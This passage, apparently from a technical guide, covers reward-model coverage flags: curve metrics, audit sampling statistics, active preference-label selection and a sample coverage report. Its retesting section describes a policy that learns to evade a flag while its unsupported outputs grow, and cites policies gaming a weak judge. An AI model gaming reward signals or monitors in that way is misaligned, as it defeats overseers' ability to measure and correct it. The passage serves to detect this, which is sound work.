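| Closer supported pairs first (a doubt score) | 21.7% | 16.4% | 4.5 points |

When 550 pairs are accepted, the doubt score has the lowest error rate, even though the accepted pairs include every unsupported one. Plotting the excess error instead reveals this problem, but requires several judges for each pair.

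People often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that this area can improve even when the model is less accurate and the score is worse at ranking its errors. A single error among the safest-looking cases has too much influence, because the curve starts at 100% error if the first accepted case is wrong. The paper proposes instead averaging the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. For a decision about one flag, a more useful measure is the largest share of traffic it can accept while keeping the error below a chosen limit.

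### Auditing with fresh labels

To test a flag in use, the developer needs new human labels on current outputs. One label that contradicts the reward model doesn't prove an error, because judges disagree about well-covered pairs too. In the following examples, an error means a clear majority of a panel preferred the response with the lower score.

Random audits usually miss rare kinds of cases. If a kind makes up a share q of traffic, the chance of drawing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, a 95% chance of finding even one example requires about 3,000 draws. Measuring the error rate for that kind to within 10 points requires about 100 examples, or about 100,000 draws.

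If n randomly chosen cases are labeled and none is an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 cases. But that rate is an average over all traffic. A type of case that makes up 0.1% of traffic and is always wrong would be missing from 74% of such samples. If the system uses best-of-n sampling, the audit should draw from the selected responses, not all the candidates.

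Auditing flagged cases is much more efficient for finding errors, but it reveals nothing about what the flag misses. Suppose a flag marks 5% of traffic, and the developer audits both groups:

| Group | Share of traffic | Cases labelled | Errors found | Error rate | Errors as a share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Passed | 95% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.95% |

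The overall error rate is therefore about 3%, and the flag catches about 68% of the errors. The 68% is uncertain because it depends on only six errors among the passed cases. The 95% interval for the error rate among passed cases runs from 0.4% to 2.2%, so the flag could be catching between 50% and 85% of all errors.

If the developer had audited only flagged cases, they would know that 40% of those cases were errors, but not that the flag missed a third of all errors. If they had used all 900 labels on random cases, only about 45 of those cases would have been flagged, and the margin of error on the flagged cases' error rate would have been 14 points instead of 6.

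The flagged cases can also give a misleading picture of the group they belong to. Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly labels 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make the classifier look wrong on all such images. Once a developer has described a flagged group in words, the next step is to draw a new sample of that group, including unflagged cases, and measure the error rate on that sample.

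### Spending new labels on gaps

Uncertainty sampling means labelling the cases a model is least sure about. For preference data, these are usually pairs with a predicted preference near 50%. People have already judged many of these pairs often and disagreed on them. The pairs can also repeat one another. *CÆNL* (2026) explains that this is why methods such as core-set selection spread their choices across the feature space.

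The politeness and correctness example shows the difference. Suppose judges have made 10,000 comparisons between polite, correct answers and rude, wrong ones. They have also made 10,000 comparisons between answers that differed only in formality, and chose the formal answer half the time. The model predicts a 50% chance that judges will prefer the formal answer in another such pair. It also predicts 50% for a polite, wrong answer against a rude, correct one, so uncertainty sampling ranks the two pairs equally.

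D-optimal design, an older statistical method, chooses the comparisons that most increase the determinant of H, the matrix from the Laplace approximation, with the weights w included. The determinant grows most when a comparison measures a new direction. With λ = 1, another formal–informal comparison raises the determinant by 0.01%, while comparing the polite, wrong answer with the rude, correct one raises it by 50%.

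Published experiments disagree about how much such choices help:

- Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets. D-optimal design and a version that accounts for earlier labels performed best and were the most stable. Reward models supplied the labels.
- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that a rule combining uncertainty with spread beat both uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design on HH-RLHF. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually came close.
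- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, selected pairs for training a policy directly. They chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implied reward. This gave little consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Other models supplied the labels here too.
- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human labels on control tasks. No active method beat its random counterpart.

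The case for using active selection to raise average accuracy is therefore weak, particularly with human labels. The first two experiments tested models on the same datasets that supplied the training pairs, where random selection covers the common kinds well. Random selection is much less efficient for filling a known gap in a rare kind. Collecting 400 labels on a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic would take about 400,000 randomly selected labels, but only 400 if the developer can recognise that kind.

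D-optimal design isn't ideal for this either, since it can use labels on kinds of responses the policy never writes. Shen and colleagues mention an alternative, G-optimality, which reduces the uncertainty of predictions for particular cases. They avoided it partly because it requires specifying those cases, but a developer with a target sample already has them. All of these rules depend on the features, so some labels should still go to randomly chosen cases, which can reveal gaps that the features don't capture.

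### Retesting as the policy changes

A flag can work well on a policy's current outputs and fail once the policy trains against it. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs are unsupported, and the flag catches 90% of them. Flagged outputs get a very low reward, so training eliminates them. The unsupported outputs that the flag misses, 0.2% of the total, are overrated by the reward model by 3 points. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy makes them e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to supported outputs, and they grow to 3.9% of the total. With half that penalty, they grow to 45%. In both cases the flag no longer marks any outputs, so someone monitoring only the flag would think training had removed the unsupported ones.

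That is a calculation, but experiments with reward signals show a similar pattern. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, the policies often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Tests on fixed data wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. *RewardUQ* deliberately excludes reinforcement learning from its tests of uncertainty methods, so its rankings may not hold there.

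A falling flag rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stayed within the labelled region. A score that the policy never trained on, such as the gold model's score in the BSPO experiments, is stronger evidence.

The developer should repeat the audit on the latest policy at regular intervals during training. If 300 passed cases contained no errors at the start and a later 300 contain nine, the error rate has risen from at most 1% to about 3%, with an interval of 1.4% to 5.6%. The developer should then stop relying on the flag until it has been rebuilt from a new target sample. Part of the planted-gap test can be repeated without new labels, by checking whether a flag built without legal documents still marks the new policy's legal answers. Keeping a second flag, based on different features, out of the reward also helps. If the second flag marks more answers over time while the first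 marks fewer, the policy may be learning to avoid the first flag.

### What a coverage report should state

Karim ends his tutorial on treatment effects with a checklist of what an analyst should report, including the estimand, the assumptions, the overlap check and the effect of trimming. A coverage report for a reward model can follow the same pattern. This is what one might contain:

| Item | Example entry |
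|---|---|
| Date and versions | Outputs sampled 1–3 March; policy checkpoint 12; reward model 3 |
| Estimand | New policy's win rate against the old one, as judged by laypeople |
| Labelled population | 50,000 human comparisons, including near-ties; no synthetic pairs |
| Target population | 50,000 pairs of old and new responses, the new ones selected by best-of-16 sampling |
| Features | 20 listed attributes of the prompt and both responses, and a compressed embedding |
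| Threshold | Density ratio above 9, fixed before anyone saw the results |
| Share excluded | 10% of traffic, nearly all agent transcripts |
| Tests of the flag | Found 17 of 20 planted gaps; marked 6% of split pairs and 12% of harmless novelty |
| Audit | 120 errors in 300 flagged cases; 6 in 600 passed cases |
| Assumptions | Judges would ignore everything outside the listed features; judges can tell which response is better |
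| When to repeat | After any change to the policy, the mix of prompts or the labelling instructions |

The report should also give the main result at more than one threshold, because the choice of threshold can change the result. In Karim's job-training example, the estimated effect on annual earnings was −$1,284 for the full sample. It was +$484 after trimming to propensity scores between 0.05 and 0.95, which kept 16% of people, and −$27 after trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which kept 11%.
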